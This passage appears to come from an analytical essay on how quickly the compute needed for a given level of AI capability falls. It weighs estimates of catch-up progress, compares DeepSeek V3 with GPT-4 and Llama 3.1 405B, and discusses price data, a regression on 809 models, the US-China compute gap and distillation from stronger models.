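The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. For models from 2023 to 2025, Scher took training compute from Epoch AI and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score level, he picked out the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line to them. The slope of the line is the rate of catch-up progress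 at that level. The median slope was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted was about 60-fold.

The slopes range from a twofold fall in compute per year at one level, based on only two models, to a 30,000-fold fall at another. The steeper line starts with Grok 3, a very large model from Elon Musk's company xAI. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less compute by Epoch AI's estimate. Scher pointed out that nobody invented a tenfold improvement that week. But outliers don't account for the whole result. When a critic objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B were inefficient and made later models look good, Scher removed both and still got 16-fold and 44-fold. His overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

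Ho and colleagues had tried much the same procedure in an appendix to their 2025 work on benchmarks. They found reductions between 2-fold and 400-fold, with a median around 10, and considered the method quite unreliable. A later Epoch AI newsletter essay also estimates about 10-fold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Its author adds that his guess might change from day to day.

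Scher's figures are also hard to apply to V3 because the lines for three of his middle levels begin in the last week of December 2024 or on 20 January 2025, apparently with V3 and R1, judging by the dates. Those lines measure how quickly other developers undercut DeepSeek, so they cannot show whether DeepSeek was ahead of an earlier trend. Unlike V3, many of the newer models in his data also reason at length before answering, which lets them reach a given score with less training by doing more work on each question.

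### What the usual figures mix together

By early 2026 three well-known estimates seemed to agree on a factor of three or four a year: the 2024 study's halving time, Amodei's guess, and one based on the prices companies charge. Steven Byrnes thinks the agreement is a coincidence. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he argues that the three describe different things and that the first two are misleading about training.

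He objects to the 2024 study because some methods help more in larger models. Suppose the transformer is ten times as efficient as its predecessor at the model sizes of 2018 and a hundred times as efficient at those of 2025. If the field adopts it in 2018 and then only builds bigger models until 2025, a study of this kind will record a further tenfold improvement in algorithms, even though nobody improved an algorithm in those seven years.

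There is experimental support for this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that at 2023 levels of compute, 72% of the measured progress, on a logarithmic scale, came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one step at a time, with transformers. Most of the rest came from a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training text. In small models, the total gain from all the innovations tested was about eightfold. At 10²³ FLOP it exceeds 20,000-fold, but the newsletter essay from Epoch AI points out that nobody ran LSTMs near that scale. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and at less than 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, so the large figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude.

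If this account is even roughly right, the historical trend is a poor guide to V3's cost. Most of the measured progress came from two changes, the transformer and the 2022 correction. GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B and V3 are all transformers released after that correction, so neither change can explain why V3 was cheaper than the other two.

Byrnes objects that Amodei's fourfold yearly gain would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years, which he finds impossible to believe of algorithms alone. He suspects double counting. When a company buys more chips, the extra traffic between them slows each one down, and engineers then work hard to restore the old speed. Amodei might count that work as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, although seen from outside, the company has bought more chips and kept them as busy as before. Byrnes estimates that better learning algorithms, apart from the transformer itself,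 have improved efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He credits mixture-of-experts designs with a factor of 2 or 3.

As a check he takes nanochat, a small model by the programmer Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train in 2019. Nanochat costs $73, some 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that this might break down as

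6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (tuning to the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600.

The total was observed, but the factors are his guesses, and he says he has no experience training language models. Excluding hardware improvements, the cost fell 100-fold in seven years, or just under twofold a year. That is slower than the other recent estimates, though GPT-2's level of performance is old and few laboratories now compete to reach it cheaply.

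The newsletter essay from Epoch AI partly agrees with him. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The essay argues that algorithms probably don't explain a gain that large, because the two designs are still recognizably similar, and it attributes much of the gain to data. AI companies now pay billions of dollars for expert-written examples, filter their text heavily, and generate more of it with other models. A company that buys better data has made real progress by any measure of catch-up, but it has moved some of its costs from chips to data.

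### Why followers can improve faster than leaders

Catch-up progress is different from improving methods at the frontier, and there are good reasons to expect it to be faster.

The first laboratory to try for a new level of capability does not know whether its approach will work or how much compute it will take, while later ones know the level is reachable and often roughly how to reach it. DeepSeek could read Meta's detailed account of Llama 3.1 before it trained V3, and most of its own methods built on published work. Leading laboratories may also spend more than they need to, because if being first by three months is worth a great deal, they will pay for a larger run instead of waiting for a cheaper method. The follower's saving then includes the extra money the leader spent to be first.

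Data also helps followers, because a strong model can generate training examples for weaker ones. Epoch AI's essay cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of an older language model, BERT, with 3% of the compute BERT needed. That counts as more than thirtyfold catch-up progress, and all of it depended on BERT.

Two effects make catching up look faster than it is. Catch-up studies pick the model that used the least compute at each level of performance, and if compute estimates are noisy, that model will often be one whose estimate is too low. Developers also have longer to tune new models to old benchmarks.

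The savings are still real, since a company that wants last year's capability pays less for it. But a laboratory that cuts the cost of an existing level of capability tenfold has not shown that it could reach a new level with a tenth of the leader's compute.

### V3 against GPT-4 and against Llama

One can test Amodei's claim without knowing what Sonnet cost by comparing V3's training compute with that of an earlier model of similar ability and checking whether the difference is larger than the time between them would explain. The result depends heavily on the choice of earlier model.

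GPT-4 is a natural choice, and RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) described V3 as "a GPT-4-level model". OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and never published its training compute. The usual outside estimate is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. V3 used 3.3 × 10²⁴ and came out 21 months later, so

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3.3 × 10²⁴ ≈ 6,

and 6^(12/21) ≈ 2.8.

V3 thus needed about a sixth of the compute, which works out to a 2.8-fold reduction a year. On this comparison, the reduction is almost exactly the historical rate from the 2024 study and smaller than Amodei's fourfold rate.

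Comparing V3 with Llama 3.1 405B gives the opposite result. Llama 3.1 405B used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and came out in July 2024, five months before V3. Compute fell 11.5-fold between the two, a yearly rate of more than 300-fold, which is above even Scher's highest average.

The table shows how much saving each estimate would predict over the two periods.

| Estimate of the yearly fall | Expected after 5 months | Expected after 21 months |
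|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| 4-fold (Amodei) | 1.8 | 11 |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's essay) | 2.6 | 56 |
| 16-fold (MIRI, median) | 3.2 | 130 |
| 60-fold (MIRI, weighted average) | 5.5 | 1,300 |
| **What V3 saved** | **11.5 (against Llama 3.1 405B)** | **6 (against GPT-4)** |

Compared with Llama, V3 did better than every rate predicts. Compared with GPT-4, it did about as well as the lowest rate predicts and worse than the other rates predict. These results cannot both describe V3 fairly, and each comparison has a flaw.

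GPT-4 is an imperfect comparison because V3 is probably better. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built from 38 benchmarks, the original GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81. V3's result on GPQA Diamond puts it beside the last two. If V3 is better than GPT-4, OpenAI would have needed more than 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it with its 2022 methods, and the true saving is more than sixfold. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much more compute it would have needed. With twice as much, the saving would be twelvefold and the yearly rate 4.2, in line with Amodei's trend. With four times as much, the yearly rate would be 6.2, putting V3 well ahead of the trend. A modest disagreement about how good V3 is can therefore change whether its low cost looks on trend.

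Assuming that the models are equally capable is less of a problem in the comparison with Llama. The two base models predict ordinary text about equally well, and V3 is better at mathematics and code, so a factor of 11 is fair or a little low. But the time between the models explains little of that difference. Most of it comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design. Google had published a successful version of that design in 2021, so Meta could have used it but chose not to. If Amodei's trend accounts for a factor of 1.8 over five months, a factor of about 6.4 remains, which is close to the sevenfold saving that Google measured for its own design. V3's advantage over Llama therefore mostly reflects a difference between two companies, and it makes little sense to turn it into a yearly rate.

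Epoch AI's essay reports that the researcher Parker Whitfill objects to studies that treat all laboratories as equally good at any given date. Some laboratories are better than others, and ignoring this could make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times too high. A comparison between V3 and one other model is far more vulnerable to this error than a study of hundreds of models. The 2024 study also mentions a rumor that GPT-4 was a mixture-of-experts model, which, if true, would help explain why V3's lead over it is so much smaller.

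A weaker form of Amodei's conclusion holds. V3 was much cheaper than Meta's best model, and perhaps no cheaper than one should have expected from OpenAI or Anthropic at the end of 2024. But an ordinary rate of progress is still an achievement for a company with 2,000 export-grade chips, because staying on the trend takes research. Calling the saving "on trend" describes its size without explaining where it came from.

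### Why the price of using a model is weak evidence

Amodei supported his case with a second comparison. Willison (2025), in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a post named after Amodei's essay, highlighted his remark that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a better model than GPT-4 and a tenth of the price to use. Prices don't safely support either his case or the opposite argument, made by many other commentators, that DeepSeek's low charges prove its training was cheap.

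According to Epoch AI's price data, V3 cost $0.48 per million tokens and Sonnet cost $6.00, or 12.5 times as much, though their scores on GPQA Diamond were nearly the same. If training costs were proportional to prices, Sonnet would have cost about $70 million to train, which is more than "a few tens of millions" suggests. The same data include Phi 4, a small Microsoft model that came out two weeks before V3. It matched GPT-4o's score at $0.12 per million tokens, a quarter of V3's price and about a sixtieth of GPT-4o's, but that price gap is weak evidence that GPT-4o cost sixty times as much to train.

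A price covers the seller's profit and the cost of running the model, and both can change while the training cost stays the same. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these parts. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price available at the time, for April 2024 to November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value, the cost of a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. They then looked only at open models, which carry little profit because anyone can host them, and removed the effect of falling hardware prices. The remaining decline was about threefold a year, but it reflects the computation needed to run a model rather than train it. Byrnes accepts the figure but thinks it comes mostly from companies distilling their best models into small ones, which makes answers cheap only after someone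 has paid to train the large model.

New models can also sell at a premium. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks had fallen 13-fold a year. The annual rate was about 75-fold just after a model first reached a score and 4.7-fold two years later. One explanation they suggest is that the first company to offer a capability can charge extra until competitors arrive. If so, a follower's low price partly reflects the end of the first company's monopoly. Gundlach and colleagues similarly found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores on GPQA Diamond and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

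The size of the fall in prices depends on how they are measured. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) assembled 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. When Zhu followed the same models from month to month, as statistical agencies do with software, prices fell by only about 10% a year. Adjusted for the improving quality of the models on sale, prices roughly halved each year. The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models use so many more tokens. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data barely altered the ranking of models, but it changed the quality-adjusted rate of decline by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of its size.

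Training cost and price can even move in opposite directions, because a company can train a smaller model on more text than is efficient and recover the expense when customers use it. DeepSeek's V4-Flash is a partial example. It took about three-quarters of V3's training compute but has only about a third of the active parameters, so the cost of answering a question fell much further than the cost of training. Judging by the two models' prices alone would therefore overestimate how much DeepSeek saved on training.

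## The view that compute still decides who leads

If methods improve everywhere at about the same rate, the laboratory with the most chips should stay ahead, because it can adopt the same improvements as everyone else and apply them to ten times as much hardware. Models like V3 would then show how cheaply a laboratory can reach a level that others have already reached, while compute would determine who reaches the next level first. The largest statistical study supports this view, though two errors or likely errors in its data weaken its main result.

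### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected the training compute and benchmark scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The three MIT researchers used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, and adjusted the scores so that random guessing counts as zero. They then fitted this equation:

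ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε.

Here y is a model's score and c is its training compute. The term δ depends only on when the model came out, so it captures progress that all developers share. The term ν depends only on the developer, and is the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder, ε, is specific to each model. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, which keeps predicted scores between 0 and 100%.

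The fitted β is 0.789, so ten times as much compute multiplies the odds by e^0.789, or about 2.2, which raises a model's score from 50% to 69%, or from 80% to 90%. A laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods would score 80% where the leader scores 90%. Many people would call those scores close, so a close score does not by itself show that the follower has better methods.

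The same slope converts any other effect into compute. An effect of size δ raises the score as much as multiplying compute by M would, provided that β log₁₀(M) = δ. Hence

M = 10^(δ/β).

For models released from July 2024 on, δ is 0.692 relative to the earliest period. That gives M = 10^(0.692/0.789) ≈ 7.5, so a developer in the earliest period would have needed 7.5 times the compute to get the same score. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, which makes the yearly rate about 3.5-fold, close to Amodei's guess. But the estimate for the middle period, from October 2023 to June 2024, is 0.702. Taken literally, these estimates mean the field had made all of its shared progress by then, so the yearly rate is only an average of uneven progress.

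Developers differ by more than that. Nvidia and Microsoft get about 61 times as much out of their compute as small developers do. Even among models from a single developer, with release period and compute held constant, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, and 45% among the 122 models from the ten main developers.

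Compute matters most among the best models. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the score of the best early model, Meta's Llama 2 70B, to compute, and 88% of the score of the best late one, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Such percentages depend on where one starts counting compute, so it is safer to look at the change from one model to the other. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, which is 2.5 points of log-odds. By the study's figures, compute rose from 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 FLOP, about 5,000-fold, and the slope turns that into

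0.789 × 3.7 ≈ 2.9 points.

Compute alone therefore predicts a larger improvement than the one observed. Shared progress adds another 0.7 points and OpenAI's advantage over Meta adds 0.3, but the individual-model term subtracts 1.3 because GPT-4.5 did much worse than expected for its compute.

Below the frontier, methods matter much more. Google's Flan-UL2 scored 16.6% with 10^23.1 FLOP, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later scored 18.0% with a fiftieth of that. Shared progress and the developers' own methods contributed about equally to the reduction. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and distilling it, so the 4-billion-parameter model needed only about 100 billion training tokens, or 10^21.4 FLOP. That figure leaves out the larger model's training, so the fiftyfold comparison overstates the reduction in compute.

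### DeepSeek's place in the regression

DeepSeek does surprisingly badly. Its developer effect is 0.282, which gives

10^(0.282/0.789) ≈ 2.3.

DeepSeek gets an estimated 2.3 times as much out of its compute as a small developer, the lowest of the ten factors. The 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 8, which includes 1, so the data cannot distinguish DeepSeek from the small developers. The same is true of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whose estimates are higher but even less certain.

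Most of the 809 models are small, so a comparison among large models is more relevant to V3. Mertens and colleagues also fitted the equation to the 61 models from main developers that used more than the median compute for that group, and found a flatter slope of 0.467. The table converts both sets of estimates into compute factors, using DeepSeek as the standard for the large models.

| Developer | Efficiency relative to small developers, all models | Efficiency relative to DeepSeek, large models only |
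|---|---|---|
| xAI | 13 | 7.0 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 4.2 |
| Anthropic | 8.7 | 2.4 |
| Microsoft | 61 | 1.3 |
| Google | 6.2 | 1.1 |
| **DeepSeek** | **2.3** | **1** |
| 01.AI | 23 | 0.6 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7.0 | 0.2 |
| Meta | 4.8 | 0.1 |
| Nvidia | 61 | – |

Among large models, DeepSeek ranks sixth of nine in efficiency, level with Google. It is about seven times as efficient as Meta, which fits the comparison between V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. OpenAI is about four times as efficient as DeepSeek. If these figures were right, DeepSeek's methods would be ordinary for a leading laboratory and exceptional only compared with Meta's.

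The study's efficiency estimates are probably too low for DeepSeek. The study lists V3's training compute as 10^25.8 FLOP, apparently because it counts all of the model's parameters rather than only the active ones. The correct figure is about 10^24.5, so the study makes V3 look 18 times less efficient than it was. How much this lowers DeepSeek's average depends on how many of its other models have the same error. If half of its large models do, correcting them would raise DeepSeek's factor about fourfold and put it level with OpenAI. Mixture-of-experts models from other companies may need the same correction, so the true ranking is hard to guess.

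### The compute figures behind the frontier result

The result for the best models depends on how much compute GPT-4.5 used, which OpenAI has not published. Mertens and colleagues took parameter and token counts for these models from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that estimates them, and they acknowledge that the figures are very uncertain. Their figure for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP (10^27.6), eight times the largest training run Epoch AI knows of, xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, an essay on the returns to larger models, puts GPT-4.5 at ten times GPT-4's compute, which would be about 2 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 could be comparable in scale to Claude Opus 4, which it speculatively lists at 1.5 × 10²⁶.

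If GPT-4.5's training compute was 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP rather than the study's figure, compute grew about 240-fold from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, not 5,000-fold. At the same slope, that growth would account for 1.9 points of the 2.5-point improvement in log-odds, or about three-quarters, whereas the study's figure implies that compute explains more than the whole improvement. Most of GPT-4.5's apparent underperformance would also disappear, because a twentyfold overestimate of its compute accounts for about 1.0 point of the 1.3-point shortfall.

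The authors anticipated this objection and repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose figures were guesses. They report that the pattern holds and that scaling remains the main source of progress at the frontier. But without the closed models, the best late model is DeepSeek-V3, which the study lists at 18 times its real compute. V3 scored 73.2% and Llama 2 70B scored 30.2%, a difference of 1.8 points on the study's scale. (The study gives a total of 2.5, which matches neither the scores nor the sum of its components.) V3 used only about four times as much compute as Llama, which accounts for 0.5 points. So compute explains only about a quarter of V3's improvement, and the rest must come from better methods and data.

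The corrected rerun therefore doesn't support the main result, but it doesn't refute it either, because V3 tops the list only when the strongest closed models are missing. Together, the two corrected comparisons suggest that GPT-4.5 reached its score mostly through compute, while V3 reached a somewhat lower score mostly through other means.

The study also relies mainly on one benchmark, so the authors repeated it on the hardest problems in MATH. Compute again explained most of the best models' scores (73% to 75%), but the estimate for shared progress rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold, and the spread among models from one developer grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. Developers may have targeted mathematics. The study also leaves out reasoning models, because training compute does not include the computation they do while answering. When the authors included ten of them, progress at the frontier depended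 less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor. The data end in March 2025, and nearly all leading models now reason before answering, so compute may well explain a smaller share of scores today.

Even with better data, a regression will also attribute to compute some of the gains from earlier research, because companies test their methods on small models and save their largest runs for the ones that work.

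### Why invention and copying may not close a tenfold gap

Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study of algorithmic progress, reached a similar conclusion using a different argument. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), he notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined, and asks what could make up for that gap. For each source of efficiency, he asks whether it helps compute-poor laboratories much more than compute-rich ones, because a technique that both can use leaves the gap unchanged.

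Ho sees some reasons why a compute-poor laboratory might invent better methods faster than its rivals. Scarcity pushes researchers toward efficiency, and a company planning an enormous training run has more to lose from a risky design. But he thinks compute-rich laboratories have larger advantages. Researchers need compute to test ideas, and some methods help more at large scale. The richest laboratories can also pay for the best people. Ho puts junior research salaries at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for purchasing power. He also points out that OpenAI and Google, both compute-rich, developed modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

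That record is weaker evidence than it looks. The original transformer needed very little compute, so Google's wealth may have mattered because it attracted the researchers rather than because it paid for chips. Ho grants that such inventions may not have needed much compute, but still counts where they happened as evidence. The distinction may not matter much for who leads, since money buys both researchers and chips.

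Copying looks more promising at first. Ho's best example is RoseTTAFold, a system similar to Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team built it within seven months, knowing only the broad outline of AlphaFold 2's design. RoseTTAFold used roughly half the training compute and scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Reasoning models spread even faster. Several laboratories had their own within months of OpenAI announcing o1, and Ho has heard that Anthropic needed only about two weeks.

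Ho gives three reasons why copying still won't close the gap. First, it takes time. A laboratory that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the rival would keep improving meanwhile. Second, the leaders can copy too, because OpenAI can read DeepSeek's papers and researchers move in both directions. Third, the effect of copying seems too small. Ho cites an economic study in which a firm's market value rose by 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology increased their research spending by 10%. He admits that this is not directly comparable, and the study provides very little evidence about training compute.

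The second reason is the strongest, because DeepSeek and Moonshot publish much more about their methods than OpenAI or Anthropic do. If anything, this gives the laboratories with more compute more to copy. They can adopt DeepSeek's attention design by reading a paper, while DeepSeek has to reconstruct OpenAI's methods from hints.

R1 fits Ho's argument least well. Epoch AI estimates that it took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and speculatively guesses 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. If the guess is right, DeepSeek came near a frontier model with a tenth of the compute by combining an efficient base model with an idea that OpenAI had shown to work. Ho treats reasoning as an exception because few inventions bring gains that large, and this one came from OpenAI. He thinks compute-poor laboratories gain more from training on stronger models' outputs than from inventing or copying techniques, but that this gain is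 probably still less than tenfold. He calls his evidence limited and allows that a big enough breakthrough could let these laboratories compete.

His argument concerns laboratories trying to keep up with the frontier. A company content to stay some months behind can get much of its savings by waiting for costs to fall as they ordinarily do. At the study's rate of 3.5-fold a year, costs fall tenfold in just under two years, and better methods or access to a teacher model shorten the wait.

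### Large models that disappointed

If compute alone determined capability, spending more on it would reliably produce a better model. These cases are the other half of the natural experiment, in which spending rose but capability improved less than expected.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as its largest model. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet (a name for an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and regarded this as "a big disaster". Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 1 to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and GPT-4.5 probably used 5 to 20 times as much.

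The regression also allows a rough comparison with V3. GPT-4.5 scored 84.6% on MMLU-Pro and V3 73.2%, a difference of 0.7 points of log-odds. At a slope of 0.789, equally efficient models would differ by that much if one had 7.7 times the compute of the other. With GPT-4.5 at 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the actual ratio is about 60. V3 was therefore about eight times as efficient by this measure, though some of that advantage must come from the reasoning ability DeepSeek transferred to it from R1.

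Yet GPT-4.5 may have performed as well as its pre-training should have made it perform. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* estimates the effect of extra pre-training compute by comparing Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months of one another, so their methods should be about equally efficient. When the essay extrapolates the trend from GPT-4, GPT-4.5 falls on or slightly above it. Scaling still worked, but researchers had found cheaper ways to improve a model, mainly in post-training.

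Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, because OpenAI had turned to scaling up post-training. But developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 is therefore an example of a company moving compute to where it was more useful rather than needing less of it.

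The evidence on xAI's efficiency is contradictory. Grok 3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, while the equally capable Claude 3.7 Sonnet took an estimated 3.4 × 10²⁵. Ho considers Grok 3 and Grok 4 probably inefficient for their size. But xAI ranks first among large models in the MIT regression. Mertens and colleagues usually required more than three models per developer but exempted xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, so xAI's high rank may reflect very few releases and one benchmark that suited them.

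Llama 4, Meta's 2025 series, is often mentioned alongside these. Ho notes reports that Meta discussed abandoning the open version of its largest model, Behemoth, in favor of a closed one. That suggests Meta was dissatisfied, but without a score to compare with Behemoth's compute, we can't tell how inefficient the training run was.

Such disappointments are unsurprising because one developer's models vary widely in efficiency. If efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with the 41-fold spread that Mertens and colleagues found, the standard deviation is a factor of about 4.3. If two equally skilled laboratories then each trained one model, one of them with ten times the compute, the laboratory with less compute would produce the better model about 13% of the time. Leading laboratories probably vary less than this, since the spread includes small specialized models. Still, compute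 can be the best predictor of who leads and fail to predict which of two particular models will be better. The public hears most about the cases in which the laboratory with less compute does better.

### How large the compute gap is

The argument from compute also requires that Chinese laboratories have much less of it. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, examined one of China's largest AI sites, built in Inner Mongolia by Huawei, the country's main designer of AI chips. They used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units on each roof, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the computers inside could draw. They left out one group of buildings because it had too little cooling for AI chips. Four others could supply 286 megawatts to computers, and three of the four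 were already running. For those three, they assumed that each was filled with the chips Huawei was selling four months before it opened.

The Horinger site has an estimated 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much compute. Two other Chinese sites probably match Horinger or slightly exceed it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, its running entry on the site, projects growth to 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

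Horinger has about 40 times the computing power of the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used for V3. If its chips ran as efficiently as DeepSeek's did, it could repeat V3's final training run in a day and a half. China therefore has enough chips for a run of that size. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) says that export controls affect individual training runs less easily than a whole ecosystem. A national shortage will limit how many experiments a laboratory can run and how many customers it can serve much more than whether it can train one good model.

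The gap looks wider when measured by chip production instead of by the largest sites. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips, some of them smuggled. Epoch AI estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of all the computing power in China, which implies a national total near 2 million H100-equivalents, and Colossus 2 alone has more than half that many.

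The gap in total computing capacity between the United States and China is smaller than the gap between their chip makers. Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, put American capacity at roughly seven times China's in November 2026. A company's position can be much better or worse than its country's. A factor of about ten reasonably describes the typical gap between a Chinese laboratory and an American leader, but it is too rough to calculate a compute factor for any particular model.

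Spending suggests a wider gap in the near future. Brookings, a research institution in Washington, compares the $53 billion that Alibaba plans to invest in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on chips and data centers between July and September 2026, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and that spending is growing fourfold a year. Huawei's shortage of fast memory should ease by 2028, but Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold by then.

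In April 2026, Ho tentatively guessed that the overall compute gap had changed little over the years and that this had kept the capability gap roughly constant. He had good data on training compute, where the gap had grown somewhat, but little on total budgets. He doubts that the capability gap will narrow much in the next two or three years, and Tang Jie, Zhipu AI's founder and chief scientist, has said that it may already be widening. Leading laboratories can also use more copies of their best models for their own research, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same.

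## The view that the cheap models learned from stronger ones

A laboratory with few chips can also benefit from a richer rival's chips by paying to use the rival's model and training on its answers. If DeepSeek and Moonshot did this on a large scale, their models rely partly on compute used by OpenAI and Anthropic, which no count of DeepSeek's or Moonshot's own training compute includes. Their low costs would then depend on heavy spending by other companies. A company that decided to spend less because DeepSeek had managed it would still need someone else to train the stronger model.

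### How a teacher's answers train a student

Quanta Magazine traces distillation to a 2015 paper by three Google researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, and says big companies routinely use it on their own models. In the dispute over low-cost models, the term has a looser meaning, which is training one model on another's answers so that it becomes more likely to choose the same next token at each point.

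Distillation helps mostly because the student model doesn't have to search for correct solutions. In reinforcement learning, a model has to find a correct solution by itself before it can learn from it. R1-Zero, DeepSeek's experimental model, wrote 512 solutions at each of 10,400 training steps, or 5.3 million in all. A good teacher's solution is usually right, and it guides the student at every token, whereas reinforcement learning gives one reward for the whole answer.

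The student's side of this is very cheap. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to distill R1 into smaller models, and Anson Ho of Epoch AI puts them at around 5,000 tokens each:

800,000 × 5,000 = 4 billion tokens.

V3's pre-training text was 3,700 times as large. Training a model of 32 billion parameters on the whole set once takes

6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

At the speed DeepSeek reached with V3, that is about 630 GPU-hours, or $1,260 at $2 an hour.

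### What the Qwen models learned from R1

DeepSeek's own smaller models are the clearest evidence of what distillation can do, because the teacher (R1), the students (Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models) and the amount of data are all public. DeepSeek fine-tuned the students on text that R1 had written, although Ho classes this as distillation in the strict sense, with access to R1's full probabilities. A paying customer of OpenAI or Anthropic could fine-tune a model on text from those companies' models in the same way, so the results are directly relevant to the accusations.

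| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came within seven points of its teacher on AIME 2024, a gap of about two of the test's 30 problems. DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with large-scale reinforcement learning and no teacher, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports an AIME score of 47.0% for that version. For a model of this size, learning from a teacher worked much better than reinforcement learning alone.

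Smaller students lost more ability on some tests than on others. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, kept 86% of R1's score on MATH. It did much worse on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science test where guessing among the four options earns 25%. It scored 9 points above that baseline, compared with 46 points for R1.

Knowledge probably explains much of the difference. Worked solutions can train a model to use its existing knowledge, but four billion tokens of them cannot replace trillions of tokens of pre-training. A small model also has little room to store facts, and even the 32-billion-parameter student has only a twentieth of R1's total parameters. Ho notes that OpenAI's "mini" models also tend to do worse on tests of recall. He would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

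The students' high MATH scores are also partly due to pre-training that Alibaba had already paid for, since Qwen2.5 was good at mathematics before it was trained on R1's outputs.
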